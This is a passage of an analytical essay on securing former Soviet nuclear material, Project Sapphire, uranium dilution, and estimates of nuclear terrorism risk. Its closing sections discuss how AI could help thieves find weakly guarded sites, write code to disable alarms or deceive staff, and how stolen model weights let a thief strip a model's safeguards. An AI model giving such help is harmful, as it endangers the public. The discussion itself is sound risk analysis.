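The Energy Department worked on the weaknesses that thieves had exploited. It listed 243 buildings at 105 Russian sites that might need better security, and estimated that the sites held about 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material. It first installed hardened doors, locks, fences and barriers to delay intruders. Later it added alarms, sensors and electronic access controls, and in some places helped move material from several buildings into one, so that there were fewer buildings to guard.

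Most of this would not have stopped an insider like Smirnov. To stop an insider, a site needs detectors at the exits and accurate records of its nuclear material. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* describes how these were introduced at one plant in Kazakhstan, where staff had recorded quantities of uranium by hand in books. American specialists helped to install detectors for metal and nuclear material, scales, accounting software, an experimental barcode system, and instruments that measure nuclear material without opening the container.

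Getting permission to enter Russian sites took years. The atomic energy ministry was so reluctant that American weapons laboratories made informal contacts with their Russian counterparts, and work at sites with nuclear material began only in 1994. The defence ministry let no Americans inside its warhead stores until 2003. In the meantime the United States bought 123 km of fencing for these stores. The ministry said it would put up the fences itself but had reportedly made little progress, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

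Work sped up after Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in 2005 to give it priority. By September 2007 the Energy Department reported that it had finished work on 193 buildings, or nearly 90%. But that percentage is based on a total of 215 buildings, and the figure falls to 79% if the total is the 243 on the department's longer list. In 2006 the department had also switched from measuring the share of material it had secured to counting buildings, so a building with a few kilograms counted as much as one with several tonnes.

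### Project Sapphire

The United States could remove nuclear material instead of guarding it if the owner was willing to give it up. In 1994 it removed roughly 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from the Ulba plant in the eastern Kazakh city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. The Soviet Union had made the uranium into fuel for its Alfa submarines and left it behind when the project ended. After 1991 the plant lost most of its orders, and its workers went unpaid for months.

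In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, arranged to meet Andy Weber, an American diplomat, in the office of a hunting-equipment company. Mette said he had uranium but didn't say how much. In December he sent Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". Officials in Washington asked for more information and then did nothing for a month. Kassenova suggests they delayed because they were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, and because nobody had organised such an operation before.

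In March 1994 Weber and an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee went to see the uranium. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* says an antique-looking padlock secured the building. Tests confirmed the uranium was about 90% U-235.

American officials considered leaving the uranium in place and paying for better security. They decided against it because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), the improvements would have been expensive, Kazakhstan could not afford to maintain them, and the Americans would never have been sure that they were working. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russia showed no interest. When the Americans first raised the matter, a junior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry asked for a share of the proceeds. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, making clear that he was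 not asking for permission. Nazarbayev telephoned President Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's once-secret *Project Sapphire After Action Report* describes the work of a team of 31 Americans who flew to Ust-Kamenogorsk in October. The uranium was in 1,032 containers, as metal, oxide pellets, fuel rods mixed with beryllium, and various residues. The team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November to repack it into 448 shipping containers. Bad weather and mechanical trouble delayed the aircraft several days. Trucks then took the uranium to the airport over icy roads, and the planes left for Delaware on 20 and 21 November.

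The team sent to protect the uranium was itself a security risk. Some of the technicians discussed classified details in their hotel, where foreigners could hear them, and phoned home on the local telephone system. The report attributes these lapses to poor preparation and a team leader with too little experience. They suggest how difficult it is to keep such an operation secret even for a month.

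The sources disagree about the amount. The after-action report gives roughly 600 kg of U-235, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 581 kg of highly enriched uranium, which at 90% enrichment would contain about 523 kg of U-235. Even 523 kg is about 21 times the IAEA's significant quantity and 55 times the U-235 in all ten seizures listed by Potter and Sokova combined. A Russian official claimed the total could not have been more than 194 kg, but the American and Kazakh accounts contradict him.

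Kazakh experts said only about 5% of the uranium was pure enough for weapons without further processing. They may be right, because most of it was mixed with beryllium, which would have left a thief with more work than the headlines implied. But removing beryllium is a chemical process, much easier than enrichment, which was already complete.

A Pentagon official said there was information suggesting that Iran knew about the Ulba plant, but reports that Iranians had tried to buy the uranium remained unconfirmed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative mentions empty canisters with Tehran addresses in the next room, while RFE/RL describes crates of beryllium addressed to Tehran but never sent. The plant produced beryllium as well as uranium fuel, so neither account proves that Iran was trying to buy uranium.

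The United States never published the price it paid for the material. Estimates range from $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods, including 102 computers, 20 cameras and several vehicles. That was cheap for so much material, but the operation depended on an owner willing to sell and a Russian government that did not object. Defense Secretary William Perry said at the time that there were no plans for another such operation.

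A later project in Kazakhstan dealt with even more U-235. From 2001, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the state company Kazatomprom moved 2,900 kg of reactor fuel from the city of Aktau to Ulba and diluted it there, for about $2 million. The fuel was enriched to 26% and contained about 750 kg of U-235. More recently, Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a possible peace deal between Iran and the United States.

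### Diluting 500 tonnes of Russian uranium

The two governments also used dilution to deal with a large part of Russia's own stock. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, far more than American analysts had thought. The physicist Thomas Neff had suggested in 1991 that the United States could buy such uranium as reactor fuel. The governments signed an agreement for 500 tonnes in February 1993, and deliveries ran from 1995 to December 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013).

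Russian plants diluted the weapons uranium with uranium of much lower enrichment until its share of U-235 was low enough for power stations. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* reports that the 500 tonnes became 15,259 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about 30 tonnes for each original tonne. Anyone who stole the diluted uranium would need a centrifuge plant to turn it back into bomb material. It was still valuable as fuel, so American power companies paid for the whole programme through their purchases. The programme supplied about a third of the enrichment that American reactors needed, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

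Reports of the price differ. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) gives $8 billion, the figure from the American company that bought the uranium. *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013), citing a Russian news agency, says Russia earned $17 billion. The larger figure may include income from sales outside the company's contract. Either way, the sales gave Russia a commercial reason to continue for twenty years, which most of the other projects did not.

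The 500 tonnes are usually described as equal to 20,000 warheads, which assumes 25 kg each. The deal was the largest single reduction in the material available to steal, but it was slow. In October 2005 about half of the uranium was still in weapons-usable form, and Russia had perhaps another 500 tonnes outside the deal. Bain (2005), in *Year End Nuclear Progress Report*, cites a Carnegie Endowment recommendation to double the pace from 30 to 60 tonnes a year. The last shipment came eight years later, so the pace cannot have changed much.

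### Grants for weapons scientists

The United States could not buy or dilute what Soviet scientists knew. Western governments feared that some weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad, so they set up science centres in Moscow and Kiev to pay for civilian research by these scientists. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia founded the Moscow centre in late 1992. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that staff at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months.

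By early 2010 the Moscow centre had awarded $836.5 million and supported more than 70,000 scientists. That is about $12,000 each over roughly sixteen years, and some of that money went to their institutes. Most recipients spent fewer than 50 days a year on the projects and worked in their usual jobs the rest of the time.

In 1995 the GAO found that some grant recipients might still be working on weapons, and critics concluded that American money was supporting Russian weapons research. The State Department replied that the grants had only ever been meant to supplement salaries. That is a reasonable answer if the aim was to keep scientists from emigrating, since one who stays at a Russian weapons laboratory has not taken his knowledge to Iran, but a poor one if the aim was to move them into civilian work. In 2007 the GAO found that fewer than half of the participants in a separate Energy Department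 programme were weapons experts, although the programme's rules required 60%.

The best evidence on whether grants discouraged emigration is Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but Russian grants made no such difference.

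The contrast with Russian grants suggests that contact with Western colleagues mattered as well as the money. But scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects in the West, or less sympathy for its enemies. The survey also asked what scientists would consider and did not measure how many left. Many who would consider a job in Tehran would never have received an offer or accepted one. None of the main members of Khan's network came from the Soviet weapons complex, which is mildly reassuring, though a scientist who went directly to a foreign government would not have needed Khan.

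### What the scorecard counts

Supporters of the programme usually cite its scorecard. The table shows selected entries from three dates, taken from Bain, NTI, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022).

| Item | Original number | August 2005 | October 2012 | May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 6,760 | 7,610 | 7,616 |
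| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 587 | 902 | 926 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 483 | 498 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 549 | 684 | 695 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 28 | 33 | 33 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 150 | 155 | 155 |
| Warhead storage sites with better security | not given | not given | 24 | 24 |

Most of these numbers concern disarmament, and only the last row deals directly with theft. The warheads in the first row are listed in the scorecard as "deactivated", which means they still need guarding, though writers often say the programme "destroyed" them.

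The scorecard's numbers also measure only outputs, so they cannot show whether Congress got the result it wanted, which was that nothing should leak. Carnegie's experts found the outputs themselves disappointing in 2005, judging that less than half of the work in Russia was complete.

### How much leakage the programme prevented

The fall in seizures after mid-1995 came too early for the programme to explain it. The Energy Department had started work at nuclear sites only in 1994, and its budget for 1995 was $73 million. By the end of 2006 it had completed the full set of improvements at only 63% of buildings. If thefts did become rarer in the mid-1990s, the main cause must have been something else. Seizures also continued, including one at Elektrostal in 2000.

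The causes are even harder to separate after 2000, because most of the American security work happened while Russia itself was recovering. The economy improved, the government could pay guards and engineers again, and Putin strengthened state control over the nuclear industry. New fences are not much use if the guards are unpaid, so the recovery probably made the American equipment more effective, and both deserve some credit.

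In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted Congress to end the programme. It said the programme had achieved very little and had paid for irrelevant projects such as housing for former Soviet officers. It also argued that the aid freed money in the Russian military's budget for new weapons and the war in Chechnya. Cato's case depends partly on whether Russia would have done the work without the aid.

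The complaint about results was fair at the time but soon became outdated. Congress banned spending on housing, and most of the missile destruction came later. The complaint about freed money is harder to dismiss. Arms treaties already required Russia to destroy many of its missiles, so American help with that work probably saved it some money.

The argument is much weaker for security, because Russia was not already spending the money that the aid supposedly freed. It had left guards unpaid, and its defence ministry was slow to put up even the fences it was given. Jasinski also reports that Russian critics complained that too much of the aid went to American companies and laboratories, which, if true, left less for Russia to divert.

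The case for the programme is strongest where it removed or diluted material. Ulba and the abandoned institute at Sukhumi both had weapons-grade uranium that Moscow no longer controlled. The uranium at Sukhumi disappeared, whereas the programme removed Ulba's, so nobody can steal it from Kazakhstan now. The comparison is not exact, because war never threatened the uranium at Ulba. The 500 tonnes that Russia diluted are no longer weapons-grade, so nobody can steal bomb material from them either. Locks and alarms probably prevented some thefts too, but they protect a site only as long as someone maintains them.

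### The end of cooperation

Russia began to withdraw before relations with the West broke down. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the Moscow science centre. In October 2012 Russia refused to renew the umbrella agreement, saying that the old arrangement no longer matched its ideas about cooperation. Russia and the United States replaced it with a narrower agreement in June 2013. The Americans could continue most of their work on nuclear security, but Russia took over and paid for the dismantling of missiles, bombers and chemical weapons.

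The United States was also reducing its spending. For 2013 the Energy Department requested $311 million for the programme that secured nuclear material, down from $570 million, mostly because it considered many of the projects finished. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two countries suspended cooperation inside Russia, although they still worked together to remove highly enriched uranium from other countries, including Uzbekistan and Georgia. Krepon observes in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P* that both Putin and majorities in the US Congress now thought the programme unnecessary. He thinks it had been possible only while Russia was weak and the United States felt generous.

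Outsiders in 2026 therefore have little direct knowledge of Russian nuclear security. They can estimate how much material Russia has, and satellite images may show a fence or a guard post. But they cannot tell from a distance whether the alarms work or whether the inventory records match the material in the building. IAEA inspectors cannot check this either, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require Russia to open its military stocks to them.

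One reason to worry about the equipment is its age. In its 2013 budget, the Energy Department planned to replace outdated security equipment at eight naval sites and up to 11 others, only a few years after it had finished the improvements there. Equipment it installed in 2008 is now 18 years old unless Russia has replaced it. Russia may well have done so, since it has more money than in the 1990s and its own reasons to protect its weapons. The lack of recent large seizures is only weak evidence that it has, because the uranium in the Moldovan case stayed hidden for so long.

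## Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism

The condition of Russia's alarms matters most if someone who would use a bomb is looking for material. Few of the thieves police caught in the 1990s had a buyer, but governments have worried ever since that a terrorist group might find the next thief before the police do. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Bunn noted that informed observers had put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on a major city within ten years anywhere from 1% to 50%.

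No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, so nobody can calculate the risk from past attacks. The estimates depend instead on a handful of failed attempts and on judgements about how hard the remaining steps would have been.

### How far Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda got

Bunn thinks that probably no terrorist group before the late 1980s both wanted nuclear weapons and had some chance of getting them. Two such groups then formed.

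Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin, a nerve gas it had made itself, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, says the cult had a 12-acre chemical weapons factory, $1 billion in the bank and serious nuclear ambitions, and that intelligence services had not noticed it. According to Bunn, the cult tried to buy nuclear weapons or material on the black market. It evidently failed, although it had far more money than Leonid Smirnov or the sellers in Munich could have hoped for.

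Al-Qaeda's first reported attempt to obtain nuclear material was in Sudan in about 1993, when its members may have tried to buy uranium that turned out to be bogus. The political scientist John Mueller, a prominent sceptic about nuclear terrorism, doubts that this happened. He points out in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) that the story comes entirely from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from the group. The man who supposedly bought the uranium says the deal never happened.

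The most worrying episode came in August 2001, when two Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan. Pakistani intelligence officers described the talks as "academic". Mueller adds that the scientists knew how to process fissile material but not how to design bombs, and that a terrorist group almost certainly could not do the processing. Allison calls them weapon scientists and emphasises their connections. They had founded a charity whose board included three generals, the owner of Pakistan's largest foundry and another scientist, who knew about weapon construction.

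Pakistani intelligence had an obvious reason to play the meeting down. Even if Mueller is right about what the two men knew, they could have introduced bin Laden to people who knew more. No one can know whether they would have, because al-Qaeda lost its Afghan base within months.

The search of that base suggests the group had made little progress. Experts from the CIA and the US Energy Department examined the documents al-Qaeda left behind and found no credible sign that it had obtained fissile material or a weapon. One document discussed openly available ideas about nuclear fuel and weapons. Files on an abandoned computer showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical ones. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks, reportedly said the group's work on a bomb never went beyond searching the internet.

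The evidence that bin Laden wanted nuclear weapons is stronger than the evidence that he made progress towards them. In 1998 he called obtaining weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) reports that in early 2003 he sought and received a ruling from a radical Saudi cleric that a nuclear attack on American civilians would be permissible if nothing else would stop American actions against Muslims. A US commission reported in 2005 that intelligence agencies had thought al-Qaeda capable of making a crude device if it could obtain fissile material. The thin evidence from Afghanistan is compatible with that judgement, because al-Qaeda never obtained the material.

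Other incidents are more ambiguous. In 2003 a Russian court heard that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. Bunn thinks the client may have been linked to terrorists, but a press report he cites describes the people convicted as "con artists". Terrorists also scouted Russian warhead stores in 2001. Belgian police later found that Islamic State members had surveillance footage linked to a nuclear research centre.

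Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site from outside with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material. This puzzled him because some research reactors that used highly enriched uranium (HEU) had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. The simplest explanation is that very few groups were trying. Terrorists may also not have known which sites held HEU, or may have expected a manhunt that would leave them no time to build a bomb.

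### Allison's bet and Lugar's survey

Allison gave the best-known high estimate in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*. He wrote that a successful attack somewhere in the world within a decade was more likely than not if governments did no more than they already were. He then bet several colleagues $51 against $49 that such an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost the bet.

Allison's figure was a judgement rather than a calculation. In *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018), he recalled adding it late, after readers of the draft told him that officials would want to know how likely an attack was now. He cited other people who were at least as worried. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was about 20% a year, which would amount to 89% over ten years.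 Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, responded that the risk was about ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to get.

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Senator Lugar sent 132 questionnaires to specialists in security and non-proliferation and received 85 back. He asked for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29.2% and the median was 20%.

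The 29% average is higher partly because four of the 79 people who answered said an attack was certain. Without those four, it would have been about 25%. The question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists, though writers often quote the 29% as the risk of nuclear terrorism alone. In a separate question, 79% of respondents said terrorists were the more likely attackers.

Lugar himself said the survey was not a scientific poll, and the experts may have been poor at such forecasts. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) tested the answers and noted that many were between 50 and 59%. Some respondents may have written 50% to mean that they had no idea.

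The survey's forecasts about states are easier to check. The same experts' median forecast was that four more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which first tested a device in 2006, has become a nuclear-armed state since. Experts who overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons to states by that much may also have overestimated their spread to terrorists.

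### Bunn's model

Bunn tried to show how such a number might be calculated. He assumed that a terrorist group could get a bomb or its material in four ways, and assigned each a probability that the group would choose it and a probability that it would work. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Both together | Share of all successes |
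|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% | 45% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Transfer by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

An attempt therefore has a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or enough material. Bunn gave the group a 40% chance of turning what it obtained into a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt ends in a detonation.

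He then assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. The chance of an attack is then 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, in any year and 29% over ten years.

Allison cited the match between this figure and Lugar's average as if each supported the other. Bunn said the match was a coincidence. His inputs were one plausible set, and he invited readers to substitute their own.

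Some of the inputs look high even given his own evidence. He counted three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the previous fifteen years. If there were no others, he wrote, the yearly chance of an attempt by each group would be 10 to 20%, which lowers the ten-year risk to between 11 and 21%. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. He also conceded that a 20% chance of success might be too high for a black-market purchase, since none of the known cases of stolen material seemed to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. Halving both the chance of acquiring the material and the chance of building the bomb lowers the ten-year risk to 8%.

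The model is more useful for comparing policies. If better security halved the chance of a successful theft, cut black-market success by 40% and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 14%. Bunn's other example is a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. His article gives a risk of 9.4%, apparently because he used the yearly risk in the formula instead of the risk per attempt. The correct result is about 15%, so the two policies reduce the risk by roughly the same amount.

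The total amount of material hardly matters in this model. A site with enough for a thousand bombs is about as dangerous as a site with enough for ten, because a thief needs only one bomb's worth and will look for the weakest site. By this reasoning, security upgrades at most Russian sites would have helped little if thieves could go to the rest, or to another country. In 2007 Siegfried Hecker told The Foreign Service Journal that he ranked Russia only fourth among proliferation threats, after Pakistan, North Korea and the world's research reactors with HEU.

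### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller reached a very different answer by dividing the task into more steps. He listed 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. The group must corrupt insiders without being betrayed or sold something useless, get the nuclear material across borders, probably during a manhunt, and set up a workshop. It must then recruit skilled people whose absence nobody will notice, keep everything secret for months, and smuggle a bomb weighing a ton or more to helpers in the target country.

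If the group has an even chance of passing each barrier, its chance of passing all 20 is about one in 1,050,000. If its chance at each is one in three, its overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion. Mueller considered even odds heavily biased in the terrorists' favour.

These figures are for a single attempt, so the one-in-a-million estimate should be compared with Bunn's 5.6%, which is nearly 60,000 times higher. Twenty steps with an 87% chance at each would also give 5.6%, so the gap between the two estimates comes from a fairly ordinary disagreement about each step, repeated 20 times. The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Splitting one barrier with even odds into two, each with even odds, halves the total chance without any new evidence about terrorists.

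Multiplying the odds like this also assumes that success at each barrier is independent of success at the others. In practice, a group that has recruited good engineers and kept them quiet is more likely to succeed at later steps too. Suppose that one group in ten is very capable and has a 90% chance of passing each barrier, while the others have about a 46% chance. The average chance at each barrier is still one half, but the average chance of passing all 20 rises to 1.2%, more than 10,000 times Mueller's figure. Second tries also raise the odds. A group that can attempt each barrier twice, with even odds each time, has a 75% chance of passing each one and about one chance in 300 of passing them all.

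When Mueller made the argument in 2009, Allison objected to his list of steps. Allison argued that a group would finish some of the steps before it tried to acquire material, so those should count as certain by then. He considered others unnecessary, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumed that someone would notice the theft and pursue the thieves, but Allison said that nobody had reported the material missing in any of 18 documented cases. Allison's claim was slightly too broad, since security forces did notice the missing fuel at Andreeva Guba, but most of the thefts of the 1990s support it.

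They also disagree about how hard it would be to build the bomb. Two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory concluded that a group without state support could hardly do it. Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, called the idea "farfetched at best". Allison replied that the American weapons laboratories had once built such a device from off-the-shelf parts at Senator Joe Biden's request. But the laboratories employ professional bomb designers, so their success is weak evidence of what a group in hiding could manage.

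Allison and Mueller both cite Theodore Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons. Allison quotes him as saying that building a bomb is "very easy" for anyone with the material. Mueller recalls that in the 1970s Taylor thought it was already too late to prevent a few terrorist bombs. That forecast was wrong, but Taylor may still have been right about the engineering if the obstacle for terrorists was getting the material.

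An estimate of one in a million is therefore much too confident. Mueller's list still shows that a group could fail at many points after obtaining the material, and that Bunn's 40% estimate for building a working bomb may be too high.

### What the quiet years show

The estimates can be roughly compared with what has happened since. The table assumes that the risk is the same every year and uses the 22 years from 2004 to 2026 for every row, although some of the estimates are a little more recent. It leaves out Mueller's figure because that applies to each attempt.

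| Estimate | Chance of an attack in ten years | Chance per year | Chance of 22 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 89% | 20% | under 1% |
| Allison, taken as 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 22% |
| Bunn's example; average in Lugar's survey | 29% | 3.4% | 47% |
| Median in Lugar's survey | 20% | 2.2% | 61% |
| Bunn's example with the odds halved | 8% | 0.8% | 83% |
| Lowest of the estimates that Bunn mentions | 1% | 0.1% | 98% |

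Garwin's estimate is almost certainly wrong. The 22 years without an attack don't rule out the others, because even a 50% risk per decade would leave a more than one in five chance of no attack in that time.

Allison defended his estimate in 2018 by writing that a coin weighted 51 to 49 towards heads will often land tails, and that proving him wrong would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack. If the risk is 50% per decade, the chance of no attack falls below 5% after 43 years, so he was roughly right if that threshold counts as proof.

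Even without proof, people can revise their estimates. Suppose that in 2004 someone thought a risk of 50% a decade and a risk of 1% a decade were equally likely to be correct. Twenty-two years without an attack are about 4.5 times more likely if the lower figure is right, so that person should now give the higher figure a probability of only about 18%. If the higher figure is 29% instead of 50%, its probability falls to about a third. The years without an attack are therefore evidence against the high estimates, but only modest evidence against one like Bunn's.

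Allison's better defence is that his warning was conditional. He had predicted what would happen if governments did nothing more, and they did a great deal. American forces killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable material, and more than 50 research reactors closed or switched to uranium unsuitable for bombs. He compares his warning with President Kennedy's fear of a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states, which helped bring about the treaty that prevented it.

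This defence works for his 2004 estimate but not for his 2018 one. By then he had weighed all that governments had done to reduce the risk against new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of American cooperation with Russia. He still put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. He said the figure came from his gut and admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy".

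He also argued that the exact probability hardly matters, because the consequences would be terrible and the precautions are cheap. Bunn's arithmetic partly supports him. If one attack caused $4 trillion in damage, even a 1% chance over ten years would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, about four times what Congress gave all the Nunn-Lugar programmes for 2012.

Mueller accepts that some precautions may be justified. He objects to the expensive ones, above all the invasion of Iraq, which he believes killed about as many people as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, if not more. An uncertain estimate of the risk can justify a better lock on a uranium store, but it is a poor basis for a war, which is certain to do great harm and whose benefit depends heavily on whether the true risk is 1% or 50%.

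### Whether a state would give terrorists a bomb

About three quarters of the 83 experts in Lugar's survey chose the black market, alone or with another answer, as the most likely way for terrorists to get a nuclear weapon or material. Only eight chose a transfer from a state as the single most likely way, although the case for invading Iraq depended partly on the fear that a hostile government would give terrorists a weapon and deny knowing about it.

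Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the fullest case against the idea that a state would give terrorists a nuclear weapon in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). They argue that a leader who did not fear retaliation could use the bomb himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if he expects to remain anonymous. They therefore look at how often investigators identify the group behind an ordinary terrorist attack.

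Investigators identified the group responsible in about 40% of attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73% of those that killed more than 100. They identified the group in 97% of attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. Investigators would search far more intensely after a nuclear attack than they did after any of these.

Identifying the group behind an attack would lead quickly to its sponsor, because few governments sponsor terrorists and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would also entrust such an attack only to a group it knew well. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press's own summary for the Belfer Center, gives the example that Pakistan would never rely on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. Mueller adds that a government would also be cautious because the terrorists might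 use the bomb on a target it did not approve, possibly the government itself.

The argument is persuasive for a government that expects to survive, but Bunn made an exception for one that does not. Retaliation does little to deter a leader who is about to lose everything anyway. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless Saddam Hussein faced imminent overthrow or wanted revenge for an attack on him.

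Other critics accepted the conclusion but thought it covered too little. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) called a deliberate transfer far-fetched and said that terrorists were much more likely to steal material and build a bomb themselves. Leah's *Article Review 25* (2013) pointed out that an individual such as A. Q. Khan could supply the material without his government's approval. Khan is not known to have sold to terrorists, but his laboratory produced highly enriched uranium. The threat of retaliation might have made Pakistan's leaders watch him more carefully, but only if they expected Washington to blame them for a transfer they had not ordered.

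### Iran's enriched uranium

In 2013, Lieber and Press counted Pakistan as the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Iran has since produced highly enriched uranium, so the list of suspects in a nuclear terrorist attack would now be longer.

Lieber and Press also argued that the fear of a transfer did not justify attacking Iran. Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, though stopping Iran from building its own weapon was a separate reason to do so. Bombing can destroy centrifuges without destroying the uranium they have enriched. If the uranium containers are buried or have been moved, inspectors have to find them and measure their contents again before anyone can say that nothing is missing. Such doubts can last a long time once the records no longer match the stock, as they did after the Soviet collapse.

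An attack may make a government more desperate, which is when Bunn thought a transfer was least unlikely. An attack could also make theft easier, if guards abandon a damaged site or insiders expect the government to fall. Kazakhstan's offer to store the uranium would address all of these problems if Iran handed over everything and inspectors could confirm that it had.

### Whether AI would help a thief

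If the National Academies are right that terrorists with highly enriched uranium might be able to build a crude nuclear device, the hard part is getting the uranium. AI could increase the risk by helping terrorists steal it or build a bomb.

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, brought nuclear and AI experts together to discuss the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) divides an attack into choosing a target, planning the attack, and carrying it out. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two.

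Their main concern was information that is already public. Licence applications, environmental assessments and court cases describe nuclear sites at such length and in such technical detail that few criminals could use them. An AI model could sift through these documents quickly and might identify a weakly protected site. That could matter a good deal if Bunn is right that the weakest sites account for most of the risk, and that terrorists may have left some of them alone because they did not know where to look.

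Some experts doubted that AI's ability to search large amounts of data was new, since older software can also do this. To carry out a theft, someone still has to enter the building and remove the material. AI might help by writing code to disable an alarm, or convincing messages to deceive or recruit staff. An insider would still have to agree to help and get past the detectors and material records, where these exist.

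The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) similarly concluded that AI could accelerate existing threats but that access to material is the main bottleneck. The two papers are not independent evidence, because they draw on the same workshops and the Forum paid for both. The workshops avoided weapon design, which would have required classified information, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could help a group that already had the material.

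Bunn's model puts the risk of nuclear terrorism over ten years at 29%. That would rise to 37% if AI raised the chance of a successful theft by half, for both outsiders and insiders, or to 41% if AI instead raised the chance of building a working bomb by half. Nobody has measured either effect, and the 29% estimate is probably too high, but the example suggests that help with construction could matter as much as help with theft.

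There is more writing about AI and weapon-building by states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), David Allison (not Graham Allison) and Stephen Herzog argue that language models may replace some of the tacit knowledge whose scarcity has held back weapons programmes. They expect AI to help governments hide a programme sooner than it helps inspectors find one, because companies improve their models continuously while monitoring tends to improve only after a crisis. They say their model of this race between hiding and detection is a way to organise the problem and cannot predict the outcome. They also mention a more sceptical view, that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes.

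A terrorist group would probably face the same difficulty, with fewer people and less time. It would also lack an enrichment plant, which advice from an AI model cannot replace.

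## Theft of AI model weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses control over how people use the model. The thief could remove many of the model's safeguards and avoid the rest by running it on their own computers.

### What a thief would get

Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights in their study for RAND (2024) partly because stolen weights spare a thief the cost of training. He needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts before training). The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and he might be able to work it out from them. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

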